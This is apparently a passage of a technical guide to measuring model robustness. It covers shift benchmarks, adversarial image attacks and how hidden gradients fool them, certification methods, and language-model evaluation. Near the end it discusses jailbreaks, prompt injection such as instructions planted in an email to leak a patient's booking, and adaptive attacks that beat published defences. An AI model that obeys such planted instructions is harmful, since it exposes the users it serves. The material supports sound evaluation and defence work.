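Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to be varied enough that a better score would indicate a general gain in robustness. Its shifts are synthetic, made by altering existing images. WILDS followed in 2020 with natural shifts, such as those between hospitals or wildlife cameras. On its tumour-detection task, accuracy fell from 93.2% on slides from the training hospitals to 70.3% on slides from another hospital. Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops for WILDS and left out others, including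 one of driving scenes, so it doesn't show how much a typical shift lowers accuracy.

Taori and colleagues tested whether gains on synthetic shifts carried over to natural ones. They ran 204 models in 213 conditions and compared effective robustness on altered images with that on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to replicate the original test set. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for deliberate attacks. Training on larger and more varied data helped more often than anything else, but the best result only reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

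Performance on some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness, predicted natural robustness better than the average across corruptions did, but training on those corruptions did not substantially improve results on the new datasets. A low mCE is therefore poor evidence that a model will work at another hospital, and the hospital still needs to test it on real X-rays from its own machines.

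### When the training data already contain the shift

Many newer image models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, which include blurred photographs, drawings and heavily compressed files. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current models still become less accurate as ImageNet-C corruptions become more severe, although their confidence moves closer to their actual accuracy because they start out underconfident.

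The harder problem now is interpreting a good score. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found web images that resembled the ImageNet-C corruptions, and observed that newer models' scores on ImageNet-C were levelling off. A high score might show that a model copes with unfamiliar images, or only that it was trained on many images with similar corruptions, such as blur.

Li and colleagues built a new test with six distortions too strange to be common on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Nineteen people took the test in a laboratory. The best models clearly beat the best person on three distortions and roughly matched the best person on the other three, although people did better than every model on the most extreme version of one of them. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become much better at handling unexpected images.

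*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reached a less favourable conclusion by controlling the training data of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. The researchers trained one copy on 57 million web images, after filtering out drawings, paintings and other renditions, and another on a random sample of the same size. The two copies scored about the same on photographs, at 39.7% and 37.0%. On renditions, the copy trained without them scored 17.8% and the other 39.6%. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to renditions therefore came from having seen them in training.

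The two results are compatible. Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained a fairly small model and changed the style of the images, while Li and colleagues tested finished models, many of them larger, on distorted images. The retraining experiment gives firmer evidence about why a model succeeds, because the researchers knew what it was trained on. Li and colleagues could only argue that their distortions were probably new to the models.

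A hospital that needs a model to handle blur can accept one that learned to do so from blurred training images, provided the test images themselves were not in the training data. But this earlier exposure matters if the hospital treats success on blur as a sign that the model will cope with unforeseen faults. Researchers rely on the same inference when they claim that a training method produces general robustness.

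Language model researchers face the same difficulty. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) presents a test using 192 pairs of datasets drawn from real users' prompts. The paper compares models tuned on one kind of prompt with models tuned on the kind they are tested on, much as Koh and colleagues did with wheat, and estimates how much the two kinds differ.

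### Unrealistic severities and tuning on the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". The mCE gives no extra weight to the most common severities, although their definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by its real-world frequency. A model that errs on 10% of images at four severities and 60% at the fifth has the same average error, 20%, as one that errs on 20% at every severity. If the fifth severity never occurs in a particular hospital, the first model will make half as many errors there. Severity levels are also only ordinal, so level 3 fog is not necessarily as bad as level 3 blur. A curve of error against a physical quantity, such as measured noise, is more useful than an average over numbered levels.

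A developer can also improve a model's score by training it on the distortions used in the test. Li and colleagues did this to check that their distorted images still contained enough information to recognise the objects. The model's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with stickers, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and supply four extra ones for use during development.

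A developer can also tune a model to the test data without training on it. If a developer builds twenty versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on shifted data, that score will probably be too high, because the test was used to choose the model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for handling new conditions is incomplete unless it states how to choose the final model. In the paper's comparison of methods under the same rules, carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best specialised methods.

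Koh and colleagues used separate sets of wildlife cameras for training, for choosing between versions of the model and for the final test. A vendor of X-ray software can separate hospitals in the same way, and a buyer should ask which hospitals' data the vendor used to choose the version on sale.

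## Measuring robustness to deliberate attacks, and proving it

Noise, blur and new machines change images in ways that don't depend on the model, whereas an attacker looks for a change that will make a particular model fail. A model can therefore cope with accidental changes and still be easy to attack, as the convolutional network in the kidney cancer study was.

### Robust accuracy and the smallest failing change

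Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still gets right under the worst change within a stated limit. Suppose a model f has n test images, each image x with a right answer y. If δ is a change to the image, ‖δ‖ its size and ε the limit, then

RA(ε) = (number of images with f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) / n.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) counts an image as a failure if even one change within the limit makes the model answer incorrectly, however many other changes do not affect its answer.

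A tester can also measure how large a change each image can take. The minimal distortion is the size of the smallest change that makes the model wrong:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y.

An image that the model already gets wrong has r(x) = 0. Robust accuracy at a limit ε is the share of images with r(x) > ε. Suppose five images have minimal distortions of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12 shades. Robust accuracy is 80% with no attack, 60% at a limit of 4 shades and 40% at a limit of 8. If robust accuracy is plotted against the limit, the area under the curve is the average minimal distortion, here 5.6 shades.

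### Two ways to measure the size of a change

Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Researchers rescale these numbers from 0–255 to 0–1, so a difference of 1 on the original scale becomes 1/255.

The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number, and the L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

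‖δ‖∞ = max |δⱼ| and ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δⱼ²).

The usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 (about 0.031) in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. They permit different alterations:

| Alteration to a CIFAR-10 image | L-infinity | L2 | Within which limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8 steps | 0.031 | 1.74 | L-infinity only |
| One value changes by 127 steps | 0.498 | 0.498 | L2 only |
| Every value changes by 2 steps | 0.008 | 0.43 | Both |

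A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without both the distance measure and the limit. L2 limits also don't carry over between image sizes. On a greyscale X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly alters each pixel by about an eighth of one shade.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Nobody can try every change within a limit, and Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is intractable in general. Testers instead run an attack, a program that searches for a change that makes the model fail. If the attack finds one, the model is not robust on that image. If it doesn't, either no such change exists or the attack missed it.

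The share of images that a model still classifies correctly under an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. The kidney networks' scores might also have fallen further under a better attack.

Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would raise or lower the model's error. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the error and moves the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. PGD misses failures when the step sizes are badly chosen or there are too few steps.

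PGD can also miss adversarial examples when a model's design, deliberately or by accident, makes its gradient unusable. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) explains one way this happens. If a developer multiplies all of a model's output scores by 1,000, every answer stays the same, but the probability of the chosen class rises to almost exactly 1. The computer then rounds the gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every value. Dividing its scores by a constant, which also left its answers unchanged, made the assessment much more accurate.

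Many early defences looked strong for similar reasons. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand an attacker who knows the whole model. Seven relied on hidden gradients.

Some simple checks can expose the problem. An attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can replace the whole image, so robust accuracy at a limit of 255/255 should be zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 study of machine learning and voting, a model still had 16% robust accuracy against one attack at that limit, so the researchers concluded that the attack was failing. Another warning sign is when an attack that uses only the model's outputs does better than attacks that use its gradient. Passing these checks doesn't prove robustness, though. Popovic,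 Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to treating the five usual signs as a conclusive test, because some models have obfuscated gradients without showing those signs.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack with no settings for the user to choose, so that its results wouldn't depend on how hard the user tried. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximize different measures of error. The third looks for the smallest change that makes the model fail. The last, Square Attack, needs only the model's outputs, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

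"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. The paper proposes AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

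RobustBench turned AutoAttack into a public ranking with fixed limits. Each entry needs a public paper, and the ranking excludes three kinds of model that AutoAttack can't reliably assess: models whose gradients are generally zero, models that involve randomness, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they give an answer. If someone finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard also shows the lower figure.

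The software raises a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks finish. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of one model whose developers had reported a score of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered that score to 18.50%, and running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%.

Small departures from the standard procedure still change the result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a shortened AutoAttack, run on a quarter of the test images, that gave scores about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. The choice of software library also matters. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. One of AutoAttack's PGD methods scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. A tester who used the second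 library would have made a model look far more robust than it was, so a report should name the attack, the library and the library's version.

### The leaderboard in 2025 and 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for L-infinity attacks, none published after 2024. The most robust model classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The best robust accuracy in 2021 was 66.56%. The top model uses the MeanSparse technique, and *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 78.21% for what appears to be the same model under a simpler attack, 50-step PGD. That three-point difference is about a third of the progress since 2021, so figures from different attacks are not comparable.

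Recent critics mostly accept AutoAttack as a useful test but dispute what the ranking means. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to ranking models at a single limit, since one model may do better against small changes and another against larger ones. When they varied the L2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 of their 20 models moved by at least five places. The problem seems milder for L-infinity, where they saw only one pair of models swap places above the usual limit.

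They propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve. For each image, they take the largest minimal distortion that any model in the comparison achieves. A model's score is its average minimal distortion divided by the average of these best values. This removes the arbitrary limit but makes the score depend on which other models are compared, so adding a strong model can lower the others' scores. A buyer with a particular threat model would do better to read the curve at the relevant limit.

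Developers can't always tell from the leaderboard which training method works best, because it compares finished models. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that the entries differ in design, training budget and use of synthetic images. A better score may just reflect more computing power.

Making a model more robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, which papers on defences rarely show. Bunzel compared each of the CIFAR-10 models with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, and found that the defended models were on average 7.59 points less accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the average loss was 8.52 points. A hospital with little reason to expect attacks could therefore see more mistakes in total if it chose the more robust product.

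The limit itself may be flawed. Croce and colleagues chose limits from earlier research that were meant to leave the right answer unchanged. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the altered images that fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fitted their original labels. A horse, for instance, might no longer look like one. People would therefore score only about 90%, and so would a model that always agreed with them. The human study was small, but the team's separate projection from model and dataset size also levelled off near 90%. A score of 75% is probably closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

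None of this research shows that attackers would stay within such limits. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to these small changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in use. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) describes progress as slow even on this "toy" problem, and argues that attacks on language models are even harder to define and measure.

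### Formal verification

Attacks can only reveal failures. To show that none exists within a limit, a tester needs a proof, and therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. Formal verification programs try to supply one by reasoning about all the permitted changes at once. For each image, the result is one of three:

- Proof: no change within the limit alters the answer.
- Counterexample: the program has found a change that does.
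- Undecided: the program ran out of time, or its reasoning was too coarse to settle the matter.

A toy model shows how the third result arises. Suppose it flags pneumonia when a score is above zero, and the score is a − b + 0.1, where a and b both equal the brightness of the same pixel. The score is always 0.1, so the model always flags pneumonia. A simple verifier tracks only the range of each quantity. If the brightness can vary from 0.4 to 0.6, the verifier treats a and b as varying independently over that range and calculates that the score lies between −0.1 and 0.3. It can't rule out a negative score, so the result is undecided.

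The verifier can do better by splitting the range into five parts, each 0.04 wide. Within each part, a − b lies between −0.04 and 0.04, so the score is at least 0.06, and the five results together make a proof. Splitting takes little computation with one pixel, but with thousands of pixels the number of parts can become enormous, which is why exact verification is hard to apply to large networks. In 2018, a network of a few hundred artificial neurons could take hours to verify on a single image. Methods have since improved, and *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) reports that certification now reaches problems as large as ImageNet.

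Suppose a verifier runs on 1,000 test images. The model misclassifies 50 before any change, and the verifier finds counterexamples for another 200, proves 600 robust and reaches no decision on 150. Robust accuracy on these images is then between 60%, if every undecided image is counted as a failure, and 75%, if they are all counted as successes. The lower figure is the certified accuracy. A tester should report both figures and the time allowed per image, since a longer run might narrow the gap.

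The certified accuracy must count only images that the model also classifies correctly, since a stable answer can still be wrong.

Proofs are attractive mainly because they end the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others break it. *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* makes this argument and treats robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, worry that people will expect too much of a "guarantee" and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. Both positions seem reasonable. A proof settles whether one set of changes to one image can fool one trained model. It doesn't cover new images, such as the next day's X-rays, or an attacker who rotates the image or tampers with the software that prepares it.

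### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for models that are too large for exact verification. It builds a new classifier from the original one by adding random noise to many copies of an image, running the model on each copy and taking the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the model gives the top answer with probability at least p, which must be above one half, then no change with an L2 size below

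R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the most common answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

Altering the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the top answer from the rest, and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. If 90% of the copies get the top answer before the attack, the centre of the cloud is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the top answer keeps its majority until the cloud has moved 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64, when its centre reaches the boundary.

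The tester has to estimate p by sampling. If the model gives the same answer for 920 of 1,000 noisy copies of an X-ray, p is at least 0.9 with 95% confidence, and the radius of 0.64 holds with the same confidence. The tester should choose the top answer using a separate batch of copies, because using the same batch for both steps can inflate the estimate of p. Someone who certifies thousands of images at 95% confidence should expect some certificates to be wrong, so a stricter confidence level is sensible.

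The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. If a vendor certifies the smoothed classifier but ships the original, the guarantee does not cover the product. The smoothed classifier is also slower, because each answer requires running the model many times.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. A standard deviation of 0.5 is about 128 shades, half the full range. If it were only 10 shades, as in the hospital's sample claim, the same p would give a radius of only 0.05. Even a radius of 0.64 doesn't cover the usual L-infinity attack, which can change every value by up to 8 steps. On a CIFAR-10 image, that radius guarantees robustness to changes of only about 2.9 steps in every value.

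### Estimating the probability of failure

A hospital may care less about the worst possible change than about how often the software will fail. It can estimate this by drawing cases at random and counting failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

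q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

No failures in 3,000 cases means a failure rate of at most about 0.1%. To bring the bound down to 0.01%, the hospital would need 30,000 cases without a failure. The cases also have to be independent. If the 3,000 X-rays come from 300 patients, ten each, and the model tends to fail on all of a patient's images or none, the bound is closer to 1%.

The bound holds only for the distribution the cases came from. Results on random X-rays from January give little evidence of how a model will perform on a new machine in June, and results on random noise give almost none of how it will perform against an attacker. For example, a model might add up the 3,072 values in a small image and compare the total with a threshold. If each value moves up or down by 8 steps at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 8 × √3,072 ≈ 443 steps. An attacker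 who moves every value 8 steps in the same direction shifts the total by 8 × 3,072 = 24,576 steps.

If an image's total is 5,000 steps from the threshold, random changes would flip the answer less than once in 10²⁷ attempts, but the attacker succeeds every time. A tester could therefore find no failures in 3,000 random samples even though the model is not robust on that image. Randomised smoothing also uses random samples, but it can support a worst-case claim because the noise is part of the classifier and a theorem links the sampled probability to every change within the radius.

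### CLEVER: estimating sensitivity

Some scores are meant to measure robustness without an attack or a proof. The best known is CLEVER, short for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to estimate a lower bound on the smallest distortion that would make a model misclassify an image.

Let g(x) be the margin, meaning the model's score for its chosen answer minus its score for some other answer. If the margin is 2 and can't shrink by more than 5 for each unit of distance, the image must move by at least 2/5 = 0.4 before the other answer wins. In general,

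CLEVER = min(g(x) / L, R),

where L is the steepest rate at which the margin changes near the image and R is the radius of the region searched.

L is hard to find. The program picks random points around the image in batches, computes the gradient at each point and records the steepest value in each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to these values and uses the upper end of that distribution as its estimate of L. In a later test on a small CIFAR-10 network, the average CLEVER score was 0.057 when the other answer was the least likely one. An attack needed an average change of 0.310, so the score was at least below the attack's upper bound, as it should be.

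*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that hidden gradients make CLEVER fail just as they make attacks fail. Its example rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before passing the image to an ordinary, fragile network. This rounding barely changes the network's answers, but it makes each pixel's value a step function, which is flat except at the jumps. Random points almost never land on a jump, so CLEVER measures a gradient of zero and returns its highest possible score.

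CLEVER's theory doesn't cover functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which the theory does cover. Random sampling still misses the ramps if they are narrow enough. He added that rounding errors can hide gradients in the same way without warning, and that CLEVER only estimates a bound and doesn't prove it.

The method's developers, Weng, Zhang and colleagues, replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intended it for designers who know how their network processes an image. Such a designer can skip the rounding step when computing the gradient, since the rounded image is nearly the same as the original. They tried this on a large ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing that hide gradients, and the preprocessing no longer raised the scores. When the other answer was the model's second choice, the average score was 0.142 without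 preprocessing, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

The solution in the reply works when the tester knows the staircase is there, but it doesn't help an outside auditor who doesn't know what is hiding the gradient. The score also remains a statistical estimate without a guarantee. CLEVER can help a developer compare versions of a network whose workings are known, but a buyer shouldn't accept its score as a certificate of robustness.

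### Output entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Low entropy means that the model is confident. A model that gives a wrong answer with 99.99% probability has almost no entropy. The formula includes neither the right answer nor any change to the input, so entropy doesn't measure correctness or stability, though some people read low entropy as a sign of stability.

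A developer can also change entropy without changing any answers. If a model's two output scores are 2 and 0, its probabilities are 88% and 12% and its entropy is 0.37. Multiplying both scores by 5 lowers the entropy to 0.0005 but changes no decisions, so robust accuracy stays the same. Croce and colleagues found that most of the models trained to resist L-infinity attacks were underconfident, while the ordinary model they examined was overconfident. Ranking models by low entropy could therefore favour the ordinary model, even though it is more fragile. Entropy may still help a hospital decide which X-rays to send to a radiologist first, provided someone has checked that the uncertain cases contain more errors.

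### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What a tester can say | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An attack finds a failing change | The model is not robust on this input at this limit | Whether a smaller change would also work |
| 75% of inputs survive AutoAttack | Robust accuracy on these inputs is at most 75% | How much lower a better attack would push it |
| A verifier proves 60% of inputs correct and stable | Robust accuracy on these inputs is at least 60% | Other kinds of change, and the undecided inputs |
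| A smoothing certificate with L2 radius 0.64 | At the stated confidence, no smaller L2 change alters the smoothed classifier's answer | Whether the answer is right, and how the original model behaves |
| No failures in 3,000 independent samples | The failure rate is at most about 0.1% for that distribution, at 95% confidence | Rarer failures, other distributions and deliberate attacks |
| A high CLEVER score | The model looked insensitive at the sampled points | Whether hidden gradients inflated the score |
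| Low output entropy | The model is confident | Whether it is right or robust |

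## Measuring the robustness of language models and AI agents

A limit such as 8 steps per pixel works for images because an image is a list of numbers. Sentences have no comparable measure of distance. Suppose the hospital is also considering a large language model assistant that answers patients' questions and books appointments. Deleting "not" from "I am not allergic to penicillin" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning, whereas "Cancel my booking" and "I can't make it on Tuesday" have no words in common but may be the same request. A tester therefore has to choose particular rewordings and check that each one keeps the meaning, rather than just limit the size of the change.

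The outputs are also harder to score. A patient's question has many acceptable answers, so the tester needs a grader that can recognise them. When there are thousands of answers to mark, the grader is often another language model, which makes mistakes too. The assistant may also answer the same question differently on different days. If the assistant is an agent, which acts through tools such as a booking database, one early mistake can spoil every later step.

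### Spread of scores over rewordings

The simplest measure of prompt sensitivity is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy over several wordings of the same questions. If Aᵢ is the accuracy with wording i, Ā is the average and n is the number of wordings, then

spread = √(Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā)² / n).

Suppose five wordings of the same prompt give accuracies of 84%, 82%, 80%, 78% and 61%. The average is 77%, the standard deviation is 8.2 points and the worst case is 61%. A hospital that writes the prompt itself can use the best wording, but if patients write their own, those who tend to use the worst wording can expect only 61% accuracy.

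A buyer who is comparing models also wants to know whether their order depends on the wording. Spearman's rank correlation measures this for two wordings and K models:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. With four models, one swap between neighbours gives 0.8.

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) summarises early research in which changes to spacing or separators caused large swings in accuracy, and the best format for one model was often not the best for another. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the grading caused some of this variation. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings each, and compared rigid marking rules with a language model as grader. The rigid rules either compared the probabilities that a model gave to the listed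 options or looked for an answer in a fixed format. The grader model received the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-2 model ranged from 25% to 90% across wordings under the rigid rules, a spread of 28 points. Under the grader model, the spread was about half a point. For the four models that both methods could score, the average rank correlation between wordings was 0.30 under the rigid rules and 0.92 under the grader model. The two methods agreed closely on a mathematics benchmark, because its marking rules could recognise equivalent expressions. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the marking.

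Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. They take this as evidence of stability, but rewording changed the result on the other 27%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Average accuracy can hide these changes, and a patient who asks once gets only one of the answers. A tester should therefore also report the share of questions on which the result changes.

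Agents seem to be more sensitive when their tasks are open-ended. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured prompt robustness as

R = min(accuracy on reworded instructions / accuracy on the originals, 1).

When tasks were reworded, most leading models lost little accuracy on simulated customer service, but several lost much more on tasks that required searching the web. The Princeton University group suggests that a customer service agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage. An agent searching the web might interpret a reworded question differently and get further from the answer at each step. A drawback of capping the score at 1 is that it hides gains in accuracy, so an agent that rises from 60% to 72% after rewording still gets a perfect score.

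Scores would vary somewhat across rewordings even if wording made no difference. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its score varies by about 4 points between runs with identical wording. A tester should measure this variation first and attribute only the excess to the rewording.

### Consistency over repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate

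outcome consistency = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task t. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

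Two older measures are also in use. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which for a single task is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ if the runs are independent. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, or pᵏ. They can separate two booking agents with the same accuracy:

| | Always completes the same 60% of tasks | Has a 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
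| Pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| Pass^5 | 60% | 8% |

The hospital can use the first agent by sending the other 40% of tasks to staff, but it can't do this with the second. However, if staff can pick out a good result and discard the rest, the second agent is more useful, because five tries nearly always produce at least one success. An agent that fails every task also scores 1 for consistency, so the consistency score means little without the accuracy.

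The number of runs affects the score. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but with K runs its average score is 1/K, because chance alone makes some tasks look consistent. That is 0.2 with five runs and 0.05 with twenty, so only scores from the same number of runs should be compared. An earlier preprint of the Princeton paper misstated this calculation, so anyone using the metric should take the formula from the final version.

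Another choice is the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could, which removes the deliberate randomness. Some variation remains because rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers can slightly change a calculation. The researchers warn that agents may be less consistent in practice if users need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy. The hospital should test at the temperature it will use.

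### Attack success rate

The usual measure of resistance to attack is

attack success rate = (goals judged achieved) / (goals attempted).

An attacker's goal might be to make an AI assistant reveal a patient's appointment to someone else. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the system's safety rules. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the system will read, such as an email. The term "attack success rate" is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, most studies count goals and not individual attacks. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at one goal and succeeds once may therefore have a success rate of 100%.

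If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

For this system, a vendor could truthfully report a 2% success rate per attempt, while a critic could report 87% within 100 attempts. A reader can't always convert one figure into the other, because the chance of success may vary between goals. If half the goals have a 4% chance per attempt and the rest have none, the average is still 2%, but only about 49% of the goals are achieved within 100 attempts.

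Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%, had used different numbers of responses for each. The first rate was based on the most promising of 392 responses per goal, and the second on a single response. In their own experiment on an old model, Llama 2, they asked each question 50 times without any jailbreak and succeeded on 83% of goals. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different grader. A researcher who allows many attempts therefore needs to show that a new method beats plain repetition.

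Studies also differ in other ways that change what the rate means:

- The attacker may use one attack for every goal or tailor an attack to each.
- The attacker may develop the attack on the same goals that the study scores, or on different ones.
- The attacker may have access to the target system while preparing, or only to a different model.

The requests used to test a system's safety are not always clearly harmful. One study's 160 "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which a system can answer without breaking any reasonable rule. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the study's ten requests about political activities and judged that only one clearly violated the provider's policy. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a system's safety.

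### When the grader makes mistakes

Even with the same goals and the same number of attempts, grading errors can distort the comparison. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader catches and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. For one attempt per goal, the expected reading is

observed rate = tα + f(1 − α).

With a true rate of 5%, a grader that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures gives

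0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.25%.

More than half of the apparent successes are false. A tester who knows both error rates can calculate the true success rate by rearranging the formula: (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 5%.

Even when the same grader scores every system, the comparison can be biased because the grader's error rates can vary with a system's style of answering. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the grader correctly identifies 76% of successes but counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. They also cite a real case in which the choice of grader reversed the order of two Claude models. A set of rules gave success rates of 24% and 40%, while a ChatGPT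 grader gave 64% and 36%.

False alarms inflate the measured success rate much more when an attack is repeated. Suppose a system never complies with an attack, but the grader wrongly flags 5% of its responses, independently each time. After 100 attempts per goal, the attack appears to succeed on 99% of goals. A tester who allows many attempts should have people check the apparent successes. To compare systems, the tester also needs people to label a sample of responses from each system, in order to estimate the grader's error rates for each one.

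### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Many developers test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that these prompts never change in response to the defence. A real attacker, however, can learn from each refusal.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers' success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting flaws in the scoring. Nasr and colleagues caution against using the results to rank the defences, because they were tested on different benchmarks.

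A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of robustness, just as surviving one attack program is weak evidence for an image classifier. A report should state whether the attackers knew about the defence and how much time and computing power they had. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of four leading models under identical conditions that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. A cost is easier to act on than a percentage, but it can fall as soon as someone finds a cheaper attack.

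### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, is trying to standardise the test. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, describe a draft with four steps:

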